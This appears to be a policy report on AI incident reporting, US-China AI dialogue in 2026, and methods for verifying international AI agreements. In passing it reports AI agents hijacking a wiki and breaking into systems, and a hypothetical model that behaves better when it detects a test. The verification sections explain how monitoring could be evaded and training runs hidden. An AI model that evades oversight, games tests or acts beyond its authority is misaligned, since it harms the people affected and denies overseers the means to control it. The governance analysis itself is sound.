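A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce it until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A state whose accident could send significant radiation across a border must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the accident's time, place and nature.

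The part most worth copying is that every party and the IAEA name a contact point available at all hours. If Australia had kept such a contact for AI incidents and OpenAI had been obliged to use it, the warning would not have sat unread in a public inbox. Governments can exchange contact details before they agree on what counts as a serious incident. They did so for nuclear accidents, and the seven-level severity scale came only in 1990.

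AI incidents can be harder to detect than nuclear accidents. Fallout sets off instruments in other countries, so a government that hides a nuclear accident can expect to be caught. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim may not notice, and the developer's home government may not know about it either. Contact points for AI would therefore work only if companies also had to report incidents.

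### Why companies and states hold back

Companies may stay silent about an incident because reporting it could give the police evidence. Albanese sought advice on whether the Medicare breach involved any offences. In June, companies also saw a report by Amazon researchers about Fable 5 lead to an export order that took the model off the market worldwide. More defensible reasons for silence are that publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it invites attacks, and that an early report may be wrong.

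OpenAI's silence about one incident is harder to excuse. It did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully address the accusation about executives.

A government may hesitate to warn another because the warning could reveal how it found out or which of its networks are weak, or could embarrass a company it regards as a national asset. The receiving government may also want secrecy, at least for a while. The tabled messages show Australian staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

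Confidential reporting would ease several of these fears, especially with some legal protection for companies that report promptly. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. For AI, the protection should not cover concealment or block claims by the people harmed, or companies could use a quick report to gain immunity.

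Protection won't help if a company has decided to say nothing. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, so that officials don't depend on the company alone. The owners of the German wiki could have used such a system. The company's employees knew best what had happened, and the confidential whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris would let people like them report an incident without going to a newspaper.

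Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face suffered an attack involving an autonomous agent in July, wants developers to share the complete record of what an agent did. Other defenders could learn far more from the full record than from a summary. But it may contain a working attack or somebody's private data, so sending it first to a testing institute that can remove the dangerous parts would be safer. Most countries have no such institute, and many have too small a market to make foreign developers report to them, so they would still depend on another government to warn them.

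## What have the United States and China agreed on?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed this in September 2026. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have no shared test, capability threshold or limit for any model. Both planned a round of the dialogue for November 2026, but by early December there was no public report that it had taken place. American officials have described further agreements, mostly on military AI, which Chinese accounts only partly support.

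### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. At the UN in 2024, however, each country backed the other's non-binding resolution on AI. The American resolution covered safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one covered helping poorer countries develop their AI capabilities.

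On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The statement required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. It is also narrow, because it does not cover how far leaders may rely on an AI system's reports when they decide. If a system reported 200 incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but almost entirely on the basis of that report.

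### Unofficial talks between scientists

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

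In Beijing they proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. In Venice they urged states to prepare together for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents, two years before Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel. In Shanghai they asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and called for red lines that others could verify.

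It is hard to show that any of this changed official policy. Scientists can agree on red lines more easily than governments, because scientists don't have to decide which company must stop work. But their statements give officials wording that experts from both countries have already accepted.

Other unofficial ("Track II") talks, in which participants don't represent their governments, involve former officials and business people. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day meeting in Beijing in October 2025, the eighth in its series. The discussions were off the record and covered semiconductors, a subject on which officials have to defend their governments' policies. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a similar dialogue on AI and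 national security since 2019.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This was a sensible place to begin, because neither country wants criminals to attack its banks with a Mythos-class model. But China's list of outcomes from the next summit, in September, doesn't include the protocol.

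Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, next discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng at trade talks in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

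Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's version of the results and lists AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets that text beside the White House's. The two versions match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a two-way channel for incidents. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently count an earlier meeting, probably the one in New York, as the first.

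The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. Washington calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the term to mean AI in general, but as researchers use it, a channel for "SI incidents" might exclude every model now in use. The governments could resolve this with a one-sentence definition, but they haven't published one.

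The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Military crisis communication is separate from the AI channel, and the governments have not said which they would use if an AI agent broke into a military network.

Chinese officials welcomed the result. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal diplomacy. The American reaction was more guarded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science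 adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what Washington wants from the dialogue. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The direct channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

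The exchange of testing practices would matter most for a shared framework, because China is outside the Network. But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that Bessent described the exchange as an expectation and that China's public summary doesn't list it. The two sides would probably share methods rather than models, because the White House objected in September to early British testing and is unlikely to let Chinese testers in. They could easily start with the Network's guide, which is already public.

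Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what both call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

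Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from one television interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should begin without human involvement.

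These versions would have very different effects. A ship's defences may fire automatically at an incoming missile because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would forbid that, but the other two probably wouldn't. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. An officer who approves 50 targets a minute from a machine's list is involved but hardly in control. Xi's remark is compatible with all three versions but doesn't mention the military. So far this is only an American account of a conversation, because Beijing hasn't confirmed any of the versions and the governments haven't published a text.

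| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed | Both confirmed it |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Established | Established | Both confirmed it |
| Next round of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" | Both planned it; no public report that it took place |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Both confirmed the plan; no published procedure |
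| Stopping misuse | A protocol on non-state groups, announced in May | A general agreement to prevent misuse | Shared aim; protocol reported by the US alone |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Agreed by both leaders | Text uses "AI" | Reported by the US alone |
| Sharing ways to test models before release | Expected | Not in the public summary | An American expectation |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen | AI in general should stay under human control | Military part reported by the US alone |

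### Are the dialogue and the channel working?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the November round. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could call that the promised exchange. But a few minutes of a one-hour summit would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

Neither government has publicly named a head of the dialogue. Bessent has been its main American spokesman, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York. Both have direct access to their presidents, which helps get an agreement signed, but neither runs a body that tests models. In the United States, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, does that testing. China has no single equivalent, though several of its research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025, partly to work with foreign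 institutes.

The channel is no further along. EconoTimes found nothing public about who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. The officials may have settled some of this privately. They could reasonably keep the telephone number secret, but a secret reporting threshold would be much less useful because companies need to know which incidents to report to their own governments.

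Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. The United States and China have had a direct telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

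Interpreting an alert is a harder problem. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Suppose American officials trace a break-in at a port to an AI agent run by a Chinese company. From experience, they think 30 of 100 such cases would be accidents and 70 deliberate attacks. They expect Beijing to send an alert after 80% of accidents, and to send a false one as a cover story after 20% of attacks. In 100 cases, that makes 24 alerts after accidents and 14 after attacks, so an alert raises the chance that the break-in was an accident from 30% to 63%. If no alert arrives, the chance falls to about 10%, because only 6 of the 62 cases without an alert are accidents.

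The channel therefore makes silence look more suspicious, which is dangerous if the company just hasn't noticed what its agent did. OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare breach. If slow detection meant that Beijing could send an alert after only 20% of accidents, alerts would be equally common after accidents and attacks, and an alert would leave the officials' estimate unchanged at 30%. So the channel depends heavily on each country making its own companies look for incidents and report them quickly.

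### Chips, Taiwan and the trade truce

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they developed their own chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions* (2026) reports that Trump's cabinet was divided over how to deal with advanced American chips reaching China.

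Export controls don't rule out safety agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles while Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But U.S. export controls make American safety proposals harder for China to trust, because Chinese officials have to consider whether a proposed limit is meant to prevent accidents or to keep China behind.

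Disputes unrelated to AI could also disrupt the talks. In Shenzhen, Xi warned that the United States must handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious upheaval in relations. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with the AI dialogue. The trade truce, which the same officials negotiate, runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Both governments would be wise to keep the incident channel separate from the dialogue, so that the channel stays open when relations are tense and a misunderstanding would do the most damage.

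### Should the two countries go further?

The main American argument against a limit is that the United States could lose its lead. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, before the Washington summit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

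This worry is understandable because the American lead is small. Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months, so a six-month pause that only American companies observed could wipe out much of the lead. The small gap also weakens the case for relying on the lead, because staying ahead doesn't protect American hospitals from people who download Chinese models. After Shenzhen, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks and called the lead the best defence. An agreement on when to publish a model's weights would address the problem more directly, but China would want something in return, quite possibly chips.

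China has its own reasons for suspicion, including remarks by Bessent. In May he said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be talks if China were leading. He added that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then roll them out to the world. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the United States wants to write the rules while it is ahead. China would find a cap on AI capability especially hard to accept, because it could make the American lead permanent.

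China has also argued for going further. Its foreign ministry called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), so Beijing presents safety talks as compatible with development. China also favours wider arrangements, including its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. That is close to what Kratsios rejects as "a globalist scheme of control", so the two governments disagree about the proper forum as well as the rules. For now a bilateral channel suits them both, since neither has to accept the other's preferred institution.

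Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that agricultural trade is an easier place to build trust than AI or chips. That may well be true, but agricultural trade won't help either government learn to recognise a runaway agent. A joint exercise with an invented incident would be a better test of the channel. Each side could send an alert, time the other's response, and check whether both understood the alert in the same way, without revealing anything about a real model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could order such an exercise without settling who should lead in AI.

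## Can one country check that another keeps an agreement?

One country can check some of what another does with AI, but it can't yet reliably check what a rival's computers have been used for. Satellites can find large data centres, and inspectors with permission could count the chips inside. Methods for showing an outsider what thousands of chips computed, without exposing the owner's secrets, are still being researched and tested in small pilots. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have published no plan for checking each other's AI.

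### Different promises need different evidence

Suppose two rival countries promise that a government body will test every frontier model before release, that no training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and that every public model will have a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons.

To check the promise about testing, the other country needs a dated test record and proof that the tested model is the one on sale. A hash, which is a short string that a computer calculates from a file such as a model's weights, can provide that proof. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, so matching hashes show that the model is the same without revealing its weights. They don't show how thorough the testing was.

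The training limit is harder to check. A developer can produce logs of a run that stayed under the limit, but the other country also needs proof that no other chips contributed to the run.

The filter needs constant checking, since the developer could switch it off after inspectors leave. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, including signed records of each tool a model calls. Such records could show that a filter ran, but not that it blocks the right questions.

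Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that most rules pose the same basic problem of establishing which model, data and code the developer used. The other country can then run whatever tests the agreement calls for. Confirming that a developer followed a rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer, because even a model trained with few operations may be dangerous.

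### A joint paper by American, Chinese and European researchers

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from the United States, China and Europe. The paper draws on past cooperation between countries and examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Obvious examples are audits for oversight, cryptographic records for proof and monitored data centres for infrastructure.

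Shih and colleagues, whose paper does not commit either government to anything, say the mechanisms vary in maturity. They say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. They also want research on verification that both sides can trust, which matters because it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a device designed only in California.

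### Declarations and audits

In the simplest method, each country declares its large data centres, chips and training runs, and auditors compare the declarations with purchase records, electricity bills and computer logs. They might notice, for example, that a site used twice as much power as its declared work required. They would also learn how much computing power the country has and which models it is developing, and rivals would want that information.

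Auditors can easily miss what a developer leaves out, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes levels of assurance, with stricter audits at higher levels. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage et al. consider this level not yet feasible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Audits therefore work today mainly with developers that aren't determined to deceive the auditor.

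### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could count chips, trace cables, read power meters and install seals or cameras. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, and Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need records of what the chips did.

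Inspections expose more sensitive information than any other cooperative method unless inspectors' access is limited. One building may serve a company, its customers and an intelligence agency. Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Random visits can still be a strong deterrent. Suppose a country has declared 20 sites, one of which breaks the rules, and inspectors visit five at random each year. They have a 5/20, or 25%, chance of visiting that site in any one year. The chance that they miss it four years in a row is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the chance that they visit it at least once in four years is about 68%.

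The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on the number of inspections. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Those inspections were for checking suspected tests, so they are only loosely comparable to random visits to data centres. If one of 20 data centres were breaking an agreement, three random visits a year would have a 48% chance of reaching it within four years, and seven would have an 82% chance.

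These figures assume that a visit always exposes the violation. If inspectors recognised it only 60% of the time, five visits a year would give a 15% chance of catching it each year and 48% over four years. If the site breaks the rules only during a four-month training run, the chance of a visit during that run is about 8%, so inspectors would depend on logs that the operator can't alter. Visiting the sites in rotation would guarantee that inspectors reached all 20 within four years, but the operator of a site they had just visited would know they weren't coming back for years.

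### Counting and monitoring chips

A chip registry would identify each advanced chip and record where it goes, from the factory to the scrapyard. Few companies can make such chips, so a registry is more realistic for them than for ordinary electronics. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A registry would show who owns the computing power and roughly where it is, but not what anyone does with it. It could fail if chips were smuggled, records were falsified, or a country built unmonitored factories.

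Chips could also help prove their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It couldn't show which building a chip was in, but it might reveal that someone had moved the chip to another continent.

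*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selects methods that governments could introduce within about a year using existing powers, technology or institutions. An exporting country can attach conditions to its export licences, but the United States couldn't simply impose them on chips that China makes for itself.

Monitoring equipment can also estimate what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Software that does this has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. A more exact method is to build a meter into each chip to count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Each side would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed,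 and existing techniques can't inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

### Proving what a computer ran

Cryptography may let a country prove what its computers did without handing over the data. One version works like this:

1. A device on the data centre's outside connections calculates a hash of everything that goes in or out.
2. The other country stores the hashes, which don't reveal the content.
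3. Later, it picks some hashes at random and asks for the original data behind them.
4. The operator supplies the data to a secure computer that both countries have inspected. This computer checks the hashes and reruns some of the work.
5. The other country learns only whether the results match and comply with the rules.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that does the first step. Each side can watch the parts it doesn't trust, so neither has to rely on the other's processors. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

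If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the other country checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however many records there are. Like spot checks on shared tests, random checking catches widespread lying with little effort but can easily miss a single serious violation.

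The device aims to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving the data centre unnoticed over the network. It can't stop the computation itself, and guards would still have to prevent someone from carrying the results out on a hard drive. Rerunning the work is also difficult, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time, and a cheat could hide information in those differences.

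Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some computations, but zero-knowledge proofs, the purest form of this technique, are still far too slow for a frontier training run. Some advanced chips have security features that can confirm what software they are running, but the versions Ansari reviewed worked on one chip at a time, and a frontier run uses thousands.

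Engineers have begun to test parts of such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which uses network devices and repeated computations to check a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing mechanisms on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these mechanisms and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting the idea, so the independent attacks on Lucid's system will be more informative than either company's account.

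### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages, hacking and human sources. These agencies are the main check on whether a declaration is complete. But they may collect secrets unrelated to the agreement, and they can be wrong. A government that accuses a rival based on an intercepted call may have to choose between proving its case and protecting its source.

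Whistleblowers can reveal things that monitoring equipment can't, such as an order to leave a training run out of official records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work against a determined state. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% if 200 people know, and 18% if 20 do. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a government that threatened their families could silence nearly all of them at once.

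A whistleblower programme would need to protect people who report violations, but limit what they may disclose and to whom, so that it can't be used for industrial espionage. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress legislate on whistleblower protections as part of making automated AI research more transparent. That would help Americans report problems in the United States, but it wouldn't help engineers in China report problems there.

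### How ready are the methods?

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms for their technical readiness. The table gives a selection.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of training |
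| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

The methods most useful for a treaty are mostly the least ready. Ansari also warns that time may be short, because controls inside chips depend on the few companies that now make the chips. If manufacturing spreads to more countries, governments will have less chance to require such controls.

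Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is more optimistic largely because it relies less on redesigned chips. They think devices outside the chip, such as network monitors, might take only months to design, build and install, but acknowledge that the difficulty and cost of using them at scale are still unclear.

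They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, even with five years of effort. That is a problem for the understanding on military AI that American officials reported after the Shenzhen summit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An inspector might confirm that a drone has an approval button, but could hardly check that a human will press it in wartime.

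### Undeclared sites and small training runs

In the inspection example, inspectors have no chance of catching a violation at a hidden twenty-first site, however many of the 20 declared sites they visit. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when they discovered a secret weapons programme that included work in buildings close to ones they had been inspecting for years.

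*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size below which others are likely to miss a data centre. Satellites can usually find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which software examining satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a country that deliberately hides a site could conceal one larger than 10 megawatts.

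Ownership records help, but they have gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the training limit. The next table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, which is plausible for an H100.

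| Limit on one training run | Time to reach it with 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training AI models with more than a set number of operations, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ across the proposals. The highest limit is the easiest to verify, because breaking it within a year takes a data centre that is hard to hide. A violator could exceed the lowest limit in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss.

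More efficient training makes this worse over time. If researchers can get the same abilities with a tenth of the computing, a training run that needed 10²⁵ operations needs only 10²⁴. The countries then have to either lower the limit, which makes it harder to verify, or accept more capable models under the old one. A developer can also split a run among several data centres or cloud companies. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained fairly small models across continents over ordinary internet connections. Chip registries and whistleblowers would still help in these cases, but visits to large data centres would help less.

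### Should agreements wait for verification?

Those who would wait argue that an agreement nobody can check may be worse than none. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The clearest example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme.

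Inspection can also make a stronger agreement possible. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. There is no comparable measurement for telling a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

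Starting sooner also has good precedents. When the 1963 talks stalled over inspections, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, though the arms race continued. An AI agreement could likewise begin with what countries can already see, such as very large data centres.

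The history of a limit on underground nuclear tests supports both camps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons in 1974 and said they would respect it even before the treaty took effect. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, though many seismologists thought the American estimates were based on wrong assumptions about Soviet geology. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with stronger checks. The early agreement gave scientists a specific limit to verify, but weak verification led to years of accusations.

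Better technology may not end such disputes. Daley argues that stronger monitoring also allows better spying, so the inspected country restricts access, and the other side, left with more doubt, demands even more. Daley therefore suggests considering an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, without capping them. Each country would get a warning of what the other was building, and a missed declaration would do less damage than a broken cap.

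How much verification an agreement needs depends mainly on what one side loses if the other cheats. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited sharing of information on emerging threats and on ways to detect dangerous abilities. If China shared less than it promised, the United States would lose little and could stop sharing, so there is no good reason to delay. But a country that kept to a cap on training while its rival cheated could fall far behind, so governments would be unwise to sign one before testing the checks against people trying hard to beat them.

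Countries can start testing ways to check compliance now. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before governments concluded a full test ban in 1996. AI is changing too fast to allow two decades of preparation, but American and Chinese engineers could begin with one rack of chips that are already on sale in both countries, and take turns trying to hide a training run on it.

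## Which institutions could host a shared framework?

As of early December 2026, no existing institution could host a complete framework for AI safety, but several could each host a part. The Network has the best testers but only ten members, while the UN includes nearly every country but has no laboratory and no power over developers. Verification is the hardest part to place, because it needs inspectors, secrecy, and the consent of both the United States and China. Researchers have proposed new bodies modelled on nuclear, aviation and physics organisations, but the US government rejects any new global structure. Britain hopes to negotiate an agreement through the G20 instead.

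### What a host would have to do

Suppose testers in Singapore find that a widely used American model behaves better when it detects a test. Scientists from many countries would need to agree on whether the finding is sound. Someone would have to turn it into a standard test, then run that test or accredit laboratories to do so. The details might help attackers, so the host institution would have to keep some of them secret. If the model began breaking into power companies' computer systems, ministers would need a place to meet within hours. If they agreed that developers should switch off similar models, someone would have to verify that the developers had done so.

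A shared framework involves six jobs: building scientific consensus, setting standards, testing, handling secrets, convening states in a crisis, and verifying. These jobs suit very different organisations. A scientific panel earns trust by publishing its evidence, but countries would soon refuse entry to an inspectorate that published everything it saw.

Five criteria help in judging a possible host:

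- **Membership.** The United States and China have most of the leading developers, so a host without both leaves a large gap. Other countries will want a say too, because they bear some of the risk.
- **Technical staff.** The host needs people who can test a model themselves, or at least spot a bad test.
- **Confidentiality.** Companies and governments must trust the host with dangerous findings and trade secrets.
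- **Legal power.** It matters whether the host can oblige anyone to do anything.
- **Speed.** Leading developers release new models every few months.

The criteria conflict. Each new member makes a host more representative, but also makes secrets harder to keep and decisions slower.

| Candidate | Membership | Technical staff | Confidentiality | Legal power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members; no China | Strong, in a few national institutes | Good between close allies | None | Months |
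| OECD and G7 | 38 and seven countries; no China | Policy analysts, few model testers | Fair | Mostly peer pressure | Months to a year |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | 40 scientists, no laboratory | Poor | None | Yearly, with some faster briefs |
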